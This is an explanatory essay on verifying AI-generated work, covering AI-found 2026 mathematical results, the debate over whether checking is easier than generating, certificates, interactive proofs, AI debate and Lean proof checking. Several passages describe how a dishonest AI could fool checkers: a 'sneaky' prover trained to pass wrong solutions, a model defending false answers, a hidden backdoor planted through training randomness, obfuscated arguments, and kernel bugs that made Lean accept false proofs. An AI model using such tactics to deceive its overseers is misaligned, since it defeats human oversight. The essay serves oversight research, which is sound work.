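Mathematics seems to meet Wei's conditions better than almost any other subject, but even there the work of checking varies. AI systems disproved two famous conjectures in 2026, and one disproof took far more work to check than the other.

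The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a point, say (*x*, *y*, *z*), to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. The map's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. The conjecture is that if this factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one. Two different points could then never land in the same place, because no map could send that place back to both.

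In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician working at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces his post. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
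- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check half of the refutation. The map sends the point (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0), because almost every term is zero. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2 and *u* is −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Both points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does (−1, 3/2, 13/2), so the map has no inverse.

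The other half is to show that the determinant is the same everywhere, which is a claim about infinitely many points. But the determinant is a polynomial, so a checker can multiply it out and see that every term cancels except the constant −2. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed both halves with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They also extended the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open.

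The counterexample is 216 characters long, and a person can check it by hand within a day, according to *We taught machines to generate answers*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times. Fortune (2026) describes AI closing questions like this one in places where the human mind can't follow, but here that could be true only of the search for the counterexample.

The same piece contrasts it with a result from May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than *n*, and eventually more slowly than *n*^1.001 or any other fixed power above 1. The model's output ran to about 125 pages, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, said he would have had a headache by page 12. Nine mathematicians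 from outside the company wrote a 19-page companion paper to make the output comprehensible.

In *Counterexample Machines*, Chavez Calva treats both results as signs that AI is well suited to finding counterexamples, since a single counterexample settles the matter while a general proof has to hold in every case. This reasoning fits the Jacobian result but not the unit distance one. Erdős's conjecture is about how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows as points are added, so no single arrangement of points can refute it. A refutation has to show that, for some fixed exponent c above 1, there are arrangements of n points, for ever larger n, with at least n^c unit distances. That takes an argument covering infinitely many cases, which a checker has to follow. Whether a result is called a counterexample is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is to check.

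The companion paper also shows that the effort needed to check a result depends on how the generator presents its work. The mathematicians explained the result in 19 pages, less than a sixth of the original length. If the model had produced something closer to their explanation, other people could have checked it with far less effort.

### Leike's case that checking is generally easier

Leike generalizes the observation into the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and bases his argument on examples from many fields. He wants the principle to hold for AI safety research too, so that people could let AI systems do the research and spend their time evaluating it.

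Solutions to problems in NP are easier to check than to find. Spectators can see who is winning a football match, although few of them could play in it. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers judge their staff in much less time than the staff spend working, and Leike argues that if they couldn't, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

Academic research is Leike's most interesting example because he admits it is notoriously hard to evaluate. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more. Reviewing it takes 12 hours if four reviewers spend three hours each. Leike reports an experiment in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk, they agreed on acceptance 94% of the time. He calls this rate incredibly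 high, since writing the papers took about a hundred times as much effort as reviewing them.

The 77% figure is less impressive than it sounds. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. At that acceptance rate, committees that agree on 77% of papers would each reject about 46% of the papers the other accepted. The reviewers clearly detect some differences in quality, especially in the best papers, but both committees could miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they are correct. Leike concludes that the principle holds at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He believes it also holds for AI safety research, and says his examples strongly support this but don't prove it.

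He also gives counterexamples. Writing one's own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very difficult. He also mentions nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients or benefits claimed on the label. Buyers can't tell without laboratory equipment, so poor products are common.

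In the signature and picture examples, the generator knows something that the checker doesn't, but can often share it. If someone hands over the picture and the key, anyone can encrypt the picture again and compare the results. When Leike presented the argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), an audience member noted that digital signatures work the other way round from handwritten ones, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. So whether a task is easy to check depends partly on how people design it.

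Leike's most serious caveat concerns outputs designed to mislead. He imagines a malicious AI that plants a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would read the training code and see nothing wrong.

### The halting-program objection

Wentworth disputes the idea that checking is generally easier than doing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He argues that people who think about P and NP come to believe this because they have been thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. Their reasoning supports the idea only for problems of that kind.

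His counterexample concerns whether a computer program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but verifying that a given program halts is impossible in general, because no single method gives the right answer for every program. Someone can run the program and wait, but if it is still running after a year, they still can't tell whether it will stop later.

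Several commenters objected that the comparison is uneven because the generator only has to write one program of its choice, while the checker has to handle any program. Programs that are trivial to write are also trivial to check, since a program with no loops and no calls to itself must stop. One commenter suggested a better example, a semiprime, which is the product of two prime numbers. Multiplying 83 by 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but recognising that 8,051 is a semiprime takes longer, and the task becomes very hard when the primes are hundreds of digits long. If the generator supplies the two primes, however, the checker only has to confirm that they are prime and multiply them. Similarly, a checker can confirm that a program halts if the program comes with a readable proof.

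Another commenter argued that checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question can never be harder than answering it, because the checker can ignore the evidence and work out the answer. This puts a useful limit on how much work a check takes, but only for tasks with one right answer. For example, a person can check the sum of two 900-digit numbers by adding them again and comparing the results, but designing a second diet doesn't show whether the first is healthy.

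In the main reply to Wentworth, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that a checker doesn't need to handle every case. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a pile of 6.0000001 inches is hard to judge, but the person who ordered it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who receives a program that might not halt can ask for one that obviously does.

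This reply is correct but limited. The checker rejects some outputs that may be correct, in effect giving up some completeness to gain soundness. Websites do something similar when they let users format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the language of web pages, which can carry harmful code. The site gives up some flexibility but no longer has to decide whether each piece of HTML is safe.

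The reply in the thread was that sending back unclear work doesn't help against an adversary, who looks for outputs that seem clear to the checker but are wrong. On this view, verification is hard because the checker has to be right about every possible input, and a hostile generator will search for the exception. Reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The everyday examples are also a biased sample, since people mostly delegate work they can easily check.

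Christiano answered that if errors in papers carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write them either. He argued that to delegate work to AI, people need only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near-certainty. That may be enough for much research and office work, but it is not enough for safety-critical uses, where a missed error can kill someone.

Christiano's better argument is that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. It may be extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but a correct claim that it has one is easy to verify, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Leike says the same about an AI that identifies a faulty line of code and an input that makes it fail. Christiano looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that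 laypeople could quickly recognise the trick once someone showed it to them. The opposing side replied that people wouldn't notice the cases where this fails, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. But Christiano pointed out that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and that a working attack proves a flaw exists even if nobody understands the attack.

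A flaw is harder to confirm when people haven't agreed on what counts as one. In his later post comparing his views with Christiano's, Wentworth argues that most of the things in his house are bad in ways he would never have noticed without a lot of research, so their makers have no reason to improve them. A commenter replied that closer study of popular products usually turns up clever ideas rather than hidden defects. Wentworth also mentions that he and Christiano debated how bad single-hose portable air conditioners are. Pointing out the supposed defect did not settle that debate.

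Checking is therefore not always easier than doing, even in realistic cases. But it takes little work when there is a clear specification and the generator supplies a short certificate that the checker can follow. The claim about flaws also holds where the specification is clear, and it suggests a way to handle outputs that are too long or too technical for a person to check alone. One AI writes the program, another looks for flaws, and the person only has to judge the flaws it reports.

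But another commenter asked how this process could end. The AI finds a flaw, the programmer fixes it, and the AI looks again. When the AI eventually reports no flaws, the programmer has to decide whether the program is safe or the AI has missed something. Each reported flaw was a claim that something exists, which the programmer could confirm. The only evidence that no flaws remain is that the AI found none, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI misses the kinds of flaws that matter.

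## How can an AI system supply evidence that a weaker checker can test?

When an AI reports no more flaws in a program, the programmer has to trust that it hasn't missed any. A certificate, meaning evidence that a weaker checker can test, would remove the need for that trust. Computer scientists worked out how to supply certificates long before language models existed, and some researchers now train AI systems to supply them.

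### Certifying algorithms

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that returns a certificate with every output.

Any two numbers have a certificate for their greatest common divisor like the one for 21 and 15. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds the numbers 4 and −5. The user confirms that 18 divides both numbers (252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18) and that 252 × 4 − 198 × 5 = 1,008 − 990 = 18. Every common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide this difference, so none can be larger than 18. The answer would be just as certain if it were a lucky guess or came from an AI trying to deceive the user.

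The program can produce the certificate with little extra computation. Euclid's method finds the divisor by taking remainders: 252 divided by 198 leaves 54, 198 divided by 54 leaves 36, 54 divided by 36 leaves 18, and 18 divides 36 exactly. The program then works backwards from 18 = 54 − 36. Replacing 36 with 198 − 3 × 54 gives 4 × 54 − 198, and replacing 54 with 252 − 198 gives 4 × 252 − 5 × 198.

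Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher came to insist on certificates because of a bug. In 1991 their software library, LEDA, gained a program that tests whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly, and a bare "no" had given users no way to notice the mistake.

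The later version gives evidence for both answers. For a planar graph, it supplies a layout with no crossings. For a non-planar graph, it identifies one of two patterns inside the graph: five points that are all connected to each other, or three points that are each connected to the same three others. Any drawing of either pattern has a crossing, so any drawing of a graph that contains one does too.

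Certificates can also show that no better solution exists. In an example adapted from McConnell and colleagues, a manager has to put 12 people into pairs, but only some pairs of people can work together. A program finds five pairs and reports that six are impossible. To prove this, it gives each person a 0, 1 or 2 so that whenever two people can work together, at least one of them has a 1 or both have a 2. If four people have a 1, three have a 2 and five have a 0, every pair uses up at least one of the four 1s or two of the three 2s, so there can be at most 4 + 1 = 5 pairs.

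McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and argue that for complex tasks no other kind is satisfactory. They also prove that any deterministic program can supply certificates of a sort without becoming much slower. But this result requires a formal proof that the program is correct, and nobody has one for a language model. For most tasks, someone must first think of a suitable certificate.

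### Interactive proofs

A checker can sometimes become confident in a claim by asking questions, even when nobody knows a short certificate for it. The standard example is graph non-isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at each point, but no relabelling turns one into the other. For large graphs, the difference can be very hard to find, and nobody knows a short certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

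Suppose a powerful prover claims that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The verifier can test the claim as follows:

1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of the chosen graph and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin flip.

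If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell whether it has received a shuffled copy of A or of B, and the verifier never has to work out how the graphs differ. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copies look exactly alike, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. It passes one round with probability 1/2 and *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in 16 million after 24 rounds.

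For interactive proofs, completeness and soundness have exact definitions, which allow a small chance γ of rejecting a true claim and a small chance δ of accepting a false one:

- Completeness: some prover can get the verifier to accept every true claim with probability at least 1 − γ.
- Soundness: for every false claim and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ.

In the graph example, γ is 0 and δ is 2⁻ᵏ. Soundness holds even against provers that know exactly how the verifier works, as long as they can't see the verifier's coin flips. *iSMC* (2026) notes that interaction adds power only if the verifier uses randomness. Without randomness, the prover could predict every question and send all its answers at once, as an ordinary certificate.

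A weak verifier can check much more if it can question the prover, the system that supplies the answer. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that such a verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no question that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an extremely long time (in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE). One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. However, the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI system has.

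### AI systems that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply this theory to trained models. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves it to a verifier, a simple program that people have written by hand and shown to be sound.

The model's ability to prove its answers is measured only as an average over typical questions. If the verifier accepts a share β of the model's answers to these questions, and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ, then at least a share β − δ of all its answers to them are correct. More importantly, the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, so a wrong answer will almost certainly fail the check, however unusual the question is.

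Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of conversations in which a prover convinced the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded when the verifier accepts them. Their experiment used greatest common divisors, with certificates like the 4 and −5 above. According to Papernotes' *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a model trained on annotated transcripts gave a correct answer with a valid proof 96% of the time. The task is tiny and ordinary software already does it perfectly, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to produce proofs. But its failures are less harmful than an ordinary model's, because in the other 4% of cases the user gets a rejection rather than a wrong answer.

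*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests much harder proofs with MERLIN-BENCH, a set of 100 cases. Each case gives an AI agent a true claim, ten minutes and one chance to convince a verifier program. The agent can write and run its own code. The table shows how many cases Sol and Terra, two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, passed on average over three runs.

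| Tier | Evidence required | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| 2 | Replies to a verifier, mostly over several rounds | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | A proof for Lean, Dafny or DRAT, three existing systems for machine-checked proofs | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| All | | 100 | 62.0 | 41.3 |

Many failures happened after the model had found the right method. Shu and colleagues examined one run of the 40 second-tier cases, in which Sol failed 16 and Terra failed 31. They judged that Sol had the right method in 8 of its failures and Terra in 7. Practical errors, such as mishandling the message protocol, occurred in 7 of Sol's failures and 18 of Terra's. Practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages and leaving time to submit, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. With general hints about the method, Terra still passed 9, but a strategy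 for the specific case raised its passes to 22.

The absolute scores don't show how often AI could certify its answers in ordinary work, because Shu and colleagues kept a case only if Sol could pass it when given a reference solution and at least one weaker model failed it. The scores do show that knowing an answer and being able to prove it are separate skills. In a safety-critical use, a model that can't prove its answers makes the system less useful but not more dangerous, since the second-tier verifiers would accept a false claim less than once in eight million attempts.

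### Verifiers that learn

Both projects need a verifier that someone can write down exactly. Nobody can do this for most questions people ask a chatbot, so researchers have also tried training the verifier.

*Prover-verifier games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports that training a model only to get the right answer to grade-school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to check. In response, the researchers trained three kinds of model against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

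*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, reports that as training went on, people working under time limits also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result matters because a style that makes correct reasoning easy to follow doesn't protect the reader from a system that has learned to make wrong reasoning look correct.

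The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, a drop in accuracy that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using two models to avoid this drop. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer.

A trained verifier lacks the guarantee of a hand-written one. *Neural Interactive Proofs* proves that players can reach their best strategies without forming a sound and complete proof system in the one-message game on which Kirchner and colleagues based their training. It also notes that training usually reduces a verifier's average error, while safety-critical uses need a limit on its worst-case error.

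Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used existing models as prover and verifier, with no extra training. The prover gives an answer supported by three to five smaller claims, and the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. They say that the formal guarantees don't carry over to such models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones, which makes it a useful filter. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer as convincingly as it could, Haiku accepted 9% of the attempts.

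On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the same verifier accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. About 81% of all first answers were wrong, compared with 85% of those it accepted, so relying on its verdicts would have been no better than ignoring them. The verifier needs less knowledge than the prover, but it still needs enough to recognise a bad argument.

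### Debate

Even a hand-written verifier has difficulty when the right answer depends on human judgement or on a vast source such as the web. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract written by an AI. The contract is correct if every passage is, but only a lawyer can judge a passage, and paying one to read them all would be expensive. Computer scientists call a source of answers like the lawyer an oracle, because the verifier can consult it but can't see how it works. The protocols behind Shamir's theorem don't work here, because they turn each step of a computation into algebra and test the algebra at random points, and nobody can write a lawyer's judgement as an equation.

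In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides who wins. Suppose one AI has read 1,024 patient records and reports that 612 describe a certain side effect, while a second AI says this is wrong. The first AI must split the 612 into a count for each half of the records. If 612 is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the second AI picks that half. The first AI then splits that half's count in the same way. After ten rounds one record is left, and a doctor settles the dispute by reading it instead of all 1,024. If the first AI's counts are all correct, the second AI loses whichever halves it picks.

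Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle the same large class of questions as interactive proofs, even when the answers depend on an oracle, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later developed doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters do a realistic amount of work and the judge does much less. Under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the computation is.

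Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. The two AIs must have equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful. Irving and colleagues themselves noted that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of the same model have equal abilities, but they may also make the same mistakes, in which case neither will challenge them.

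In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater gives an argument with a flaw that is very hard to find, even for an equally capable opponent. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of these claims is false, but it can't tell which one without finding a factor, which may be beyond any existing computer. Here the honest debater could show the judge the test instead. In a dispute about a long scientific argument there may be no such test, and the judge would see a detailed case on one side and an opponent who can't find anything wrong with it on the other.

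Experiments with language models have given debate modest support. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judges did better with two debaters than with a single AI adviser, but only slightly better than they did alone.

### One prover and a few judgements

Chen and colleagues ask whether a single prover could be enough. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that it is not enough in general, because no single-prover proof works for every computation that uses an oracle. For example, if the question about the 1,024 records is whether the number with the side effect is odd, one false judgement reverses the answer. A verifier who checks ten records at random will miss it 99% of the time, and can be sure of catching it only by checking every record.

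This argument fails if a few wrong judgements would not change the answer. Suppose the question is whether more than half the patients had the side effect, and the true count is 612. The AI would have to misreport at least 100 records, about 10% of them, to change the answer from "yes" to "no". Checking 30 records at random would then find at least one misreported record more than 95% of the time. If there were a hundred times as many records, with the same proportions, 30 checks would still be enough.

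Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Where later questions depend on earlier answers, the result must also survive the knock-on effects. The simplest of their protocols for robust computations has three steps:

1. The prover writes down every question to the oracle and every answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can't change the list afterwards without being caught.
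2. The prover gives a short proof that the computation, run with the answers on this list, leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the real oracle.

The number of entries to check is proportional to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the length of the computation. In the side-effect example, the verifier could have sampled records without help. The protocol is useful when a long computation turns the judgements into a result, because the second step shows that the AI did that computation correctly. The protocol's soundness assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier.

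Robustness is hard to achieve in safety-critical work. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can often make a task robust by asking several experts each question and taking the majority answer. This deals with occasional human mistakes but does little against a dishonest prover. Suppose five lawyers judge each of a contract's 1,000 passages. The AI could hide one dangerous passage by misreporting just three of the 5,000 judgements. The verifier would have to check more than 3,000 judgements at random to have a 95% chance of finding one of those three. Questions about overall quality are often robust, but the question of whether a contract, a treatment plan or a program contains a single dangerous error is not.

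Chen and colleagues have another protocol for computations that aren't robust, which applies when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier needs to consult the oracle only once, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false version will almost certainly differ from the true one at a random point. The protocol could therefore work with a database, which can be encoded as such a polynomial, but not with a lawyer's judgement, which can't.

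### When the verifier is a person

Chen and colleagues treat human judgements as the definition of a correct answer, and a program does the checking. In many uses a person has to do the checking, and people get tired and make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person can still play the verifier. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay fixed during the review. Three further conditions concern the checks:

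- Each check that counts as evidence has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability, even if the AI presents its evidence in a confusing way.
- The person can complete enough checks before getting too tired.

Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most *q*, and the person performs the check correctly with probability at least *c*. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person performs incorrectly, so it passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) and *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ. A true claim can also fail, because the AI may give a poor reply or the person may make a mistake. If the AI replies adequately with probability at least *a*, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at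 least (*ac*)ⁿ. Extra checks therefore reduce the chance that the person accepts a false claim but increase the chance that they reject a true one.

In the main example, someone multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, and claims that the result is C. A checker could repeat the whole multiplication, but a test due to Freivalds is quicker. The checker chooses a random list *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times *r*. A wrong C passes at most half the time.

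In this example, a checker should accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones. If a person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, they could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, five quick tests lower this to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Four tests would be too few even for a perfect checker, because a wrong product could pass all of them one time in 16. With six tests, the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct products would fall below 90%.

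In another example, the checker can't make enough checks to find an error reliably. An AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser breaks this claim into 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. The organiser checks requirements chosen at random, so that the AI can't steer attention away from a problem. If only one requirement fails, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. An organiser who performs each check correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, but the example allows only 20.

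Going through the whole list twice would be better. It takes 200 checks and would miss a single conflict only 1% of the time, provided that mistakes on the two passes are independent. But this is an ordinary double check, with no help from the AI. Random checks save a person work only when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. They do in the matrix example, because a wrong entry anywhere in the table affects at least half the possible tests. A random check of a schedule has little chance of exposing a single hidden conflict, unless someone finds a way to present the schedule that raises that chance.

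The human error rates in both examples are assumptions, since no people took part in the study. To use the method in a hospital, someone would have to measure how reliably nurses or pharmacists carry out each check, including late in a shift and on wrong answers that an AI has presented persuasively.

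## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A proof assistant is a program that provides a language that leaves nothing to interpretation and checks proofs written in it. Once a proof is written in this language, a computer can check millions of steps. In 2026, AI systems used a proof assistant called Lean to certify solutions to some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

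### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Suppose a library contains a proof that if a number is even, its square is even. To show that 14² is even, a mathematician gives this function a proof that 14 is even. Lean confirms that her proof is of the statement the function requires, and would reject a proof that 15 is odd. A long proof consists of many such steps.

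People and AI systems rarely write out every step of a proof. They use commands that search for the missing steps, and some of these commands are complicated programs with bugs. The bugs do little harm because a small program called the kernel then checks every step. The kernel should reject a wrong step whether it came from a mathematician, a faulty command or an AI trying to cheat.

This allows people to accept proofs that nobody could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof was about 17 million lines of Lean long. By the next day, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the checker on it and declared full confidence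 in the result.

### What still has to be right

The trusted base of a Lean proof does not include its author, but it does include:

- the kernel, along with the computer that runs it and the software that displays the result
- the axioms, which are the assumptions the proof starts from (most mathematics in Lean uses the same three, but an author can add others)
- the definitions of the terms in the theorem
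- the statement of the theorem.

Definitions can mislead a reader who assumes they are the usual ones. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Statements can also be true for trivial reasons. Lean will accept a one-line proof that the Riemann hypothesis is false for every natural number below zero, because there are no such numbers. A theorem with twenty conditions may have two that contradict each other, which is much harder to notice, and the theorem then holds whatever its conclusion is.

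Someone therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof. For a set of results OpenAI released in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), anyone able to exploit that bug already had simpler ways to cheat. It didn't affect Comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from authors who may be dishonest.

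The other bug was worse because it got past even Comparator. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account of how it was found. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix within an hour. Anyone can rerun earlier proofs on the corrected kernel, which is much easier than asking mathematicians to read them again.

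Several programmers have written independent kernels for Lean, and slides from Lean (2026) name three of them. A bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another, as the Hindustan Times article notes, which is a good reason to expect the kernels to catch accidental errors. But a dishonest proof can exploit a different bug in each kernel. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the July bug in Lean's own kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent one, as the later release notes from Lean (2026) acknowledge. The developers had recently fixed the nanoda bug too, and they advised people who check untrusted proofs to update both programs.

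A correct kernel doesn't help if the software around it misreports the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a screen on which Lean's usual blue check marks appear beside a very short proof of a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years. The trick used a flaw in Lean's function for extracting pieces of text, not in the kernel.

### Three certificates from 2026

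The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is, roughly, how much the value changes on average when that variable flips. According to the conjecture, unless the polynomial is nearly constant, some variable has an influence of at least 1 divided by a fixed power of the degree *d*, however many variables there are. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, found by an unreleased Anthropic model, with a bound of about 1/*d*⁶.

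In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) explains why this matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm reads its data *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the bits of the data. An ordinary computer can imitate it by repeatedly reading the most influential unread bit, until the remaining bits barely affect that probability. The theorem implies that the number of reads this takes grows only as a fixed power of *T*. So on most random data, a quantum computer can't have an exponential advantage in answering yes-or-no questions.

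The certificate covers four theorems, and two independent implementations of Lean confirmed them. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that, according to the proof's documentation, human readers must still confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture that Aaronson and Ambainis published. No machine has checked the written paper, and one of the theorems depends on a result by other researchers that nobody has translated into Lean.

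Aaronson didn't yet understand the proof himself when he wrote about it. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. He had good reason to be careful, since an attempted proof he wrote about in 2019 contained an error. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an explanation of the new proof for other mathematicians. A certificate can't prevent people from drawing the wrong conclusion from a true theorem. Aaronson had to correct the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had told his followers that the proof ended the dream of quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones. The proof has no effect on, for example, the best-known quantum method for factoring numbers, which relies on data with a strong pattern.

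For the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, human readers had added less by the end of November. The conjecture is that on any shape with flat sides, in any number of dimensions, one can get from any corner to any other along the edges in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. It matters because the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, moves along the edges of such a shape. If some corners are too far apart, no rule for choosing the next edge can always be fast.

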